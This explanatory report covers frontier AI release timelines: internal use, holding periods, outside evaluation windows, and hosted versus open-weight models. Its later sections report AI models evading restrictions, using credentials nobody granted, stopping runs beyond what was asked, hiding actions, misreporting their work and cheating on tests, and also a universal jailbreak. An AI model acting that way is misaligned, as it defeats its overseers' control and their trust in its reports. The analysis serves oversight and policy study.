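# How much time there is to decide between building a frontier AI model and its effective release

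## What is decision time, and between which dates is it measured?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models over months, and most people first hear of one when it launches to customers. A model can have effects before then. Staff may use it while it is still in training, outside evaluators and selected customers may get access before the public, and someone could steal or leak a copy. Anyone who wants to stop, limit or prepare for a model may therefore have to act well before the launch.

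Decision time is the period in which a given decision-maker can make an informed decision about a model. It runs from the date they know what the model can do to the date of its first consequential use, meaning a use of the model, or of something it has found, with effects that nobody can easily undo. Both dates are hard to determine because of how developers make a model.

### How a model comes into being

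A model's core is its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use. They train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that people prefer or for mathematics and code that a program can check. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add filters,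 a chat interface and other software. The stages often overlap.

Throughout training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. A late checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, use, or lend to someone outside while training continues.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model in the spring of 2026, illustrates how hard it is to say when a model is finished. Staff got the first early version on 24 February. Anthropic kept training the model and changed the training process several times in response to its behavior. The card describing the final version came out on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Some of the slowest tests, in which biology experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, used an earlier checkpoint with its safeguards removed. Anthropic relied on automated comparisons to argue that this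 checkpoint was about as capable as the final version.

Training need not end at release either, since developers keep updating models that customers already use. A model's capabilities may also grow while its weights stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to post-training and to giving models more computing power when they are used. Better tools and surrounding software also help. A model that fails at a task in March may manage it in May because someone connected it to the right program.

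### The dates

Since no single day marks completion, it helps to keep seven dates apart.

| Date | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Capability exists | Some checkpoint can do the task, whether or not anyone has tried |
| First internal use | The developer's staff give the model real work |
| Capability known | A test or an incident gives a particular decision-maker evidence good enough to act on |
| First outside access | Someone outside the developer, such as an evaluator or a chosen customer, uses the model |
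| General release | The public, or any paying customer, can use it |
| Weights in other hands | Someone outside the developer holds a copy of the weights, through publication, theft or a leak |
| Equal models elsewhere | Another developer's model, or one whose weights anyone may download, reaches the same capability |

The order of the dates varies, and some may never occur. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that a company may keep a model for its own use throughout the model's working life and never release it generally. The first date can usually be identified only in hindsight.

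The date of first internal use is hard to fix exactly, because there is no sharp line between testing a model and working with it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the unclear line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" among the gaps in current rules. Researchers also disagree about what internal deployment covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, restrict the term to systems available only to the organisation that built them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, even if the public can use it too. This disagreement matters little for dating first internal use, which is counted from the day real work starts.

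Outside access often comes before general release. Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos Preview with some pilot users, and its launch post for a later model, Claude Fable 5, quotes results from customers who had already tried it. A developer can plan to widen access step by step (staged release). *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, treats the period of limited access as a head start for defenders, who work with the new model while attackers are still one generation behind.

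Effective release is the point at which people the developer does not control can use a capability, whether or not anyone announced it. None of the seven dates exactly matches it. A stranger using stolen weights counts as effective release, but chosen partners using the model under contract, through the developer's own servers, do not. Effective release also applies to a capability more than to a product. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but automated filters diverted requests about cyberattacks, and much of biology, to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. The public therefore got the model's ordinary programming ability that day, but got its hacking ability only to the extent that users could get around the filters.

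### How to count it

Let K be the date on which a given decision-maker knows what the model can do, and C the date of first consequential use. Then

decision time = C − K

in days. A positive number means that knowledge came first. Zero or a negative number means that the effects had begun by the time the decision-maker knew, and all that remained was to deal with them.

In an invented example, a company finishes training a model on 1 March. On 3 March its staff start using it to write code for the company's own systems, work that is hard to undo later. On 25 March tests reveal a dangerous skill. The company tells the government on 10 April and releases the model to everyone on 1 May, when the public first learns of the skill. Whether to use the model internally and whether to release it are separate decisions, each with its own C.

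| Decision-maker and date of knowledge | Internal use (3 March) | General release (1 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, 25 March | 22 days too late | 37 days |
| Government, 10 April | 38 days too late | 21 days |
| Public, 1 May | 59 days too late | 0 days |

The government had 16 fewer days than the developer's 37 because reporting was slow, and a phone call on 25 March would have prevented that loss. Faster reporting would not have helped with internal use. For that, the company would have had to test sooner or start work later. The figures also assume that nothing goes wrong. If someone steals the weights on 20 April and uses them that day, C moves up to that date, which cuts the developer's 37 days to 26 and the government's 21 to 10, though nobody would know this at the time. Even without a theft, the figures are upper limits, since the government has to use its 21 days to check what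 it hears, find a legal power to act and agree on what to do.

Mythos Preview followed a similar pattern. Signs of unusual strength appeared during training, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model widely. The review found no reason to stop. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in internal use, and Anthropic wrote that it had been "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the early versions. Decision time for internal deployment was therefore negative with respect to that risk, although Anthropic eventually judged the risk manageable. Decision time for general release was positive. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic therefore decided to give it only to selected partners.

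K is rarely as clear as in the invented case. A training curve gives a hint, a test gives better evidence, and an incident may be conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, so a developer can have test results and still not know either.

Outsiders know less than the developer, because they mostly depend on what it chooses or is obliged to tell them. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers and the public cannot measure or govern the risks of internal use while they can see so little of it. Early access can close part of that gap for a government, but it may still miss a particular finding. American officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on 9 June, so they had reason to know how capable the model was.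 They seem to have learned only after the launch that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of those safeguards. The government therefore had time before release to consider the model's general ability, but apparently none to consider the bypass, and what it could still do about the bypass depended on where the weights were.

### Hosted access and released weights

Anthropic offered Fable 5 through hosted access, meaning that customers sent requests and received answers while the weights stayed on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. On Friday 12 June, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend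 access* (2026). It did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter against the bypass.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world in very little time. It is less clear whether the order was wise. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a minor flaw. It also reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the last date in the sequence had already passed for this skill, and switching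 off one model protected nobody from it.

Even so, withdrawing the model does not take back the answers that users received between 9 and 12 June. Someone who used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw. Answers can also be used to train another model (distillation), which then gains some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic had also built a filter against this.

Weights that have left the developer's control are a different case. A carmaker that discovers a fault knows roughly how many cars it built, and nobody can make another without a factory. Weights are a file, and a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original, so one person who downloads it can supply everyone else. Taking down the download page stops only the people who have not found a copy. Running a large model still requires expensive chips, which limits who can use a copy, but the developer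 does not control that limit.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with over 3 million downloads a month.

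*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, slow it down, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a customer and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on. The paper also recognizes real benefits of open weights, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and adaptation to languages that the big companies neglect. Developers keep a limited ability to trace a released model's descendants through built-in watermarks or fingerprints, but they cannot recall the copies they trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates these tracing measures as harder to sustain than on a hosted service.

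This affects which date can serve as C. A developer that hosts its model keeps some power to limit the damage after general release, as long as no one else obtains the weights. When a developer publishes the weights of a new model, general release, effective release and other people obtaining the weights have all happened by the day of publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats the publication of the weights as the critical boundary and focuses on what developers do before it.

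## How long do developers hold a new model before release, and how much of that time is testing?

Developers seldom publish when they finished training a model or when their staff started using it. The few intervals on record range from about four weeks to about seven months, and hardly any two start and end at the same events. Developers' own tests take up much of this time because they run alongside training and internal use. Outside evaluators get less time, from three working days to four weeks in the documented cases for models launched since early 2025. In September 2026, a government institute that had tested earlier models reportedly got no access before launch.

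### Holding times on record

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, in March 2023. The interval is long partly because it includes all of the post-training. Testing began early. OpenAI recruited outside experts in August 2022, according to a passage from its system card (the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model) quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen compiled the passages in that paper with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the result.

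A much looser estimate comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in early 2025 that the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken place nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The company held the model for two to five months if Amodei meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one. It is also unclear whether "training" meant pretraining or the whole process, so the remark is too imprecise to show whether holding times were rising or falling.

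Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and gave it a limited release 42 days later, on 7 April. Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require it to limit the release.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly launched a different model, Fable 5, which is slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. This was 63 days after Mythos Preview's limited release and 105 days after its first internal use. Ability of this class therefore took 105 days to get from Anthropic's staff to ordinary customers. That is not how long Anthropic held Fable 5, which had its own period of internal use before launch.

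For two later Anthropic models, the knowledge cutoff gives a rough upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. The cutoff is the date of a model's latest training material, and training cannot end before that material exists. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the cutoff of Claude Opus 5 as May 2026, and Anthropic dated the model's system card 24 July. For Fable 5.1, the cutoff is June 2026 and the launch came on 1 September, according to Anthropic. In both cases, no more than about three months passed between the cutoff and the launch. Working checkpoints may have existed before the cutoff, but a gap of seven months between the end of pretraining and release, as with GPT-4, is possible here only if Anthropic added the newest material after pretraining.

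For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the wait is measured from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged it could no longer rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which confirmed that Astra meets the threshold. A limited number of organisations got access that day and paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

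Those 27 days are closer to a measure of the time available to decide on release than of how long OpenAI held the model. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new controls, so some version of Astra was already running inside the company when OpenAI recognised the danger. The 27 days do not measure how long the model had existed by then.

| Model | Counted from | Counted to | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
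| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", 9 to 12 months before early 2025 | Release in June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Mythos-class ability | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
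| Claude Opus 5 | Knowledge cutoff, May 2026 | System card, 24 July 2026 | Under 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's statement on the Critical level, 7 August 2026 | First release, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Knowledge cutoff, June 2026 | General release, 1 September 2026 | 3 months at most |

The only Google entry in miclchen's compilation is for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

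Developers don't plan to release every model they train. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and other work, and that did noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. An average of the time between training and release would leave out these models, which may include some of a company's strongest.

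### Why companies hold a model, and why they let it go

The dates are missing partly because nobody can say exactly when a model is finished, and partly because competitors could use the date of first internal use to work out how far ahead the company is. Anthropic writes that it finds it hard to be fully open about how much AI speeds up its own research "for competitive reasons", and a date of first use is similar information. It published the February date for Mythos Preview while explaining a review it had never held before.

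Evaluators who know more cannot always publish what they know. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its text. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But it noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR listed the kinds of access it had received but did not say how long it had that access.

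Competition gives developers a strong incentive to release models quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as Anthropic's "most capable model for technical work", on 9 November. The gaps are 45, 39 and 69 days. If a company on that schedule held each model for seven months, it would always have several finished models waiting, and would be selling one that its own staff had long since replaced. It could also lose its lead over rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the V4 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was only three to six months behind the leaders in April 2026, so a seven-month hold would have used up their lead.

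A developer also earns no revenue from customers on a model it is holding, although it has already paid for the chips and electricity used to build it. Internal use offsets part of this loss by making staff more productive, and that part may be large for a company that uses AI to build the AI it sells.

Computing capacity can delay a release or hasten it. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training or research, so a company short of chips may prefer to launch late or on a small scale. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it said its capacity to serve the model was very limited because high-end computing was scarce, Transformer reported.

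Developers have a reason to delay release, because a model that only staff can use is much less exposed to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in April 2026 that the US had evidence of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" from China. A company that keeps its best model in-house also keeps the advantage it gives the company's researchers.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for holding back Mythos. In April, the company said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, according to its launch post for Fable 5. The gap between April and June thus depended on how quickly it could build filters. Anthropic wrote that it had put the strength and coverage of the filters first "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would make them more precise afterwards. It therefore accepted that the filters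 would block some harmless requests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual hacking tasks, and Transformer considered it about level with Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. To limit misuse, OpenAI relied on refusals and on a programme that gave vetted users more freedom. The two companies made opposite decisions about the general release of comparably dangerous models, so how long a company holds a model depends at least as much on its confidence in its filters as on what the model can do.

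Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a less flattering explanation for restricted access. He suggested that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify a company's control over AI, and called the approach "clearly incredible marketing". His view calls for caution because he runs Anthropic's main competitor and had just made the opposite choice. A hold can both bring publicity and serve safety, and its dates alone do not show the developer's motive.

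### How long outside evaluators had

The time outsiders get with a model before launch is better documented than the hold itself, but the record is still far from complete. For models up to GPT-5.5, the table below follows miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR reports. METR confirms in its own report that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The row on METR's work with Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio works on biological risks, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

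| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before launch, three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | First access 7 days before launch, under a week to evaluate |
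| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before launch, no formal assessment |
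| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None |

miclchen warns that many launches had outside tests of unknown length, so the cases with a published figure may not be typical. Evaluators who first get access a week before launch also have less than a week for testing, because they have to connect their software, repeat failed runs and write up their findings. Only GPT-5 and, by METR's own count, o3 come near the 20 business days given as appropriate for most such evaluations in the European Union's code of practice.

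Testers had longer access to earlier models. People OpenAI recruited to attack GPT-4o had access to various versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch on 13 May. By that September, METR had o1-preview for six days and the smaller o1-mini for twelve. The comparison is imperfect, because the GPT-4o figure covers a whole programme with many participants and the o1 figures cover one organisation.

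The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had made a similar change, cutting the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the short deadlines applied to both staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, and quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

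When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety practices and pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework. A policy document is better evidence of which tests a company intends to run than of how many days testers had, which was the eight sources' complaint.

The published windows fit the newspaper's account for early 2025, when METR had GPT-4.5 for a week, but they do not shrink steadily after that. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 that summer, two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the autumn, and ten business days on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a year later. The shortest window in the table was three working days, in February 2026.

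The model in that case was Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo indicated that it had less working time than these dates suggest. It concluded that it would need new experiments, which would take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and said it would not give a formal assessment. Anthropic therefore decided to launch the model without the assessment for which it had given Apollo access, though the lack of an assessment is not evidence about whether Opus 4.6 was deceptive.

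It is harder to explain why the UK institute had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before release in September 2026. Ticong notes that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, which might be why a British body did not get it. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, after a review by the US government, and the institute still tested that model. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and neither side disclosed whether it would get Mythos 5.1 later. An evaluation after release can still find faults, but customers are already using the model by then.

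Besides time for testing, a decision requires time to act on the findings, and that period was often shorter than the tests. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before OpenAI launched it. The UK institute tested Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November 2025 and finished three or four days before the launch. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. A few days is enough time for a company to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model and have outsiders test it again.

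### What evaluators miss in a short window

The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards generally. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own campaigns with outside attackers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But time ran out before the institute could properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the repair. The repair may well have worked, but the institute's experts were in the best position to confirm it because they had found the jailbreak.

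Evaluators may also test a different version of the model from the one customers get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Developers can give evaluators weeks with a version that will still change, or wait for the final version, in which case the results apply to the product but arrive days before launch. Sending several checkpoints in succession helps only if evaluators have time to repeat their tests on each one.

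Developers face the same trade-off in their own tests. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5, with its refusals removed, for the tests in which experts tried to get help with biological and chemical weapons. It ran some other biology tests on the final model. Anthropic expected the two versions to have "broadly similar" dangerous abilities, which is plausible because they are versions of one model, but this time it did not compare them directly.

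New skills require new tests, which take a long time to make. When METR examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5 for Anthropic, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find the upper limit of the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit. It would have had to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR judged the model unlikely to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

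METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it packed code into its intermediate answers that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

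| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other models. Evaluators could redesign the tasks so that cheating does not help, but they cannot do that properly during a two-week window.

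OpenAI's work on Astra shows how quickly tests can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, even at its lowest reasoning effort. Part of that score may reflect memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a later one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. A test like this could not have existed much before August, so an evaluator who had started in the spring would not have had it either.

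A short window before release makes it harder to test a model on long tasks, though less so than one might expect, because a project that takes a person several weeks need not take a model that long. In one exercise for Mythos 5, two-person teams had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting rice against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The slower part is often the work people have to do, such as finding specialists, measuring how well people do on the same task and judging open-ended answers by hand. Some effects also take time to observe, such as how a model behaves over weeks of real work with changing instructions.

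### In-house testing during training

Developers can reasonably answer complaints about short windows by pointing out that most testing happens inside the company, before the outside evaluator's week begins. Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidates and the trend across training, so it can notice a sharp rise in a dangerous skill well before the model is finished. In its report on GPT-5, METR also considered it ideal for developers to run evaluations before or during training and to fit them to their training plans, since some dangers can arise before public release.

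Staff use of a model before release provides evidence that no evaluator could collect in a week. Anthropic relied mainly on its researchers' extensive daily use of Mythos 5, and the failures they saw, to conclude that the model could not replace them. The company's automated research tests were no longer much help, because the model beat the best human threshold on all but one of them. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra in simulation and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also restricted early internal use of Astra, and wrote that this experience shaped the safeguards for customers.

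However, this evidence takes time to accumulate, so a short hold weakens it too. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 (its tests of whether the model behaves as intended) rested on somewhat weaker evidence than the August assessment of Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. Anthropic did not think this changed the overall conclusion.

In-house tests can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed through several launches. While preparing the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic found a fault in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one. Runs had used different types of processor, which affected the measured speed, and the problem extended to every earlier run. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from about 35 times the baseline speed to about 51. OpenAI discovered that one of its biology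 tests showed the model a label revealing how many correct answers to expect. Both companies found and published these errors themselves, which counts in their favour, but Anthropic had by then used figures from its test in a series of system cards.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which an outside team found in six hours, is a more direct reason to want outside testers as well. Outside evaluators bring different methods and have no launch date to meet. In-house teams know the model better and have more time with it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Shakeel Hashim made this objection in Transformer, arguing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should decide whether its own model is safe to release.

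More testing time would not remove every doubt. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misconduct in internal use, since a company that detects such behaviour would probably notice something worse. But if a later model shows less of this behaviour, it may have improved or may only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators cannot determine which through a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

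## When does a new model go to work inside the company that built it?

Anthropic staff start using a new model while it is still being trained, and this practice is better documented there than at other developers. Until February 2026, staff could use a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour review before that step, and it plans to repeat the review for later models. Other developers disclose less, but early internal use is not new. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before launch. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

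### What the model does there

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the Mythos Preview system card, describes how the company uses the model internally. Staff use it for research, security, safeguards and training other models. It writes code, generates training data and often works as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It can use the company's computing power but has no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic calls it highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

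Models also help to run experiments and check other models. One researcher asked Mythos Preview to end an evaluation that no longer produced useful results. While Mythos Preview was in training, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to summarise several hundred thousand records of the new model's behaviour and rate how worrying each one was. Researchers then reviewed the summaries. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

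Stix and colleagues sort such work by how much of it the company hands to the model. An employee may use the model as an assistant, give it part of a project, or let it act as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions across the whole project. In 2025, they could only speculate about internal models' permissions, because companies had published almost nothing about them. They expected internal versions to have more access to confidential code and computing power than public ones, and perhaps weaker safeguards, since safeguards often make a model less useful. Anthropic has since confirmed that its model Mythos Preview had wide access. The company wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that limiting its access was not enough to rule out any of them.

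### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks": AI research, engineering, making training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

Read strictly, the first definition stopped covering Mythos Preview when the first pilot customers got access, although the model's work at Anthropic went on as before. The definition also leaves out a public model that writes training code for its successor. Charnock and colleagues reject it for this reason, arguing that most of the important questions, such as how much autonomy a model has and who checks its work, are the same whether or not the public can use it too. They propose the term "unreleased model" for one that only its developer can use. Such models pose a separate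 problem because it is especially hard to assess what they can do, and therefore how much harm a thief could cause with one.

Each definition helps with a different end of decision time. The exclusive definition identifies the period when outsiders cannot try the model themselves, so what they know depends on the developer. The definition based on privileged tasks identifies work with lasting consequences, because the results of that work can end up in the next model.

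### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the review because training had shown a large jump in ability, and it wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model (one with goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) acting against the company from inside its systems. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, where the model could have acted on company systems. Only a small testing group had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) ran roughly a dozen quick checks in parallel, including these:

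| Check | Question it addressed |
|---|---|
| Automated audit in many simulated situations | Does the model misbehave? |
| The same audit with the model's internal awareness of being tested suppressed | Does it behave well only when it suspects a test? |
| Tests of its ability to evade safeguards | Could it get past monitoring if it tried? |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | Does it hide dangerous abilities? |
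| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much can it work out without leaving text to inspect? |
| Replay of a week of real coding requests from staff | How does it handle the work it is about to get? |
| Review of its recent behaviour in training | Have warning signs already appeared? |
| Attacks by security specialists | Would it help to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys? |

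The team combined the results into a single recommendation, which Anthropic's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The testers and decision-makers therefore all worked for the company that wanted to use the model.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it received malicious hidden instructions and told the user instead of following them. But it was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. And it sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

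### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents. The model got around restrictions to finish a task, used credentials nobody had given it, or, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation run, stopped colleagues' runs too. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done, and in a few it put internal material where outsiders could see it. Nearly all the incidents, including the worst, involved early versions, and Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

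In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had included too little testing on long tasks, where the company expected the most trouble. The automated auditor struggles to simulate very long sessions convincingly. A small testing group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

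The problem with rare behaviour can be put in numbers. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. If the rate were exactly one in a million and the same in every session, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* sessions would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

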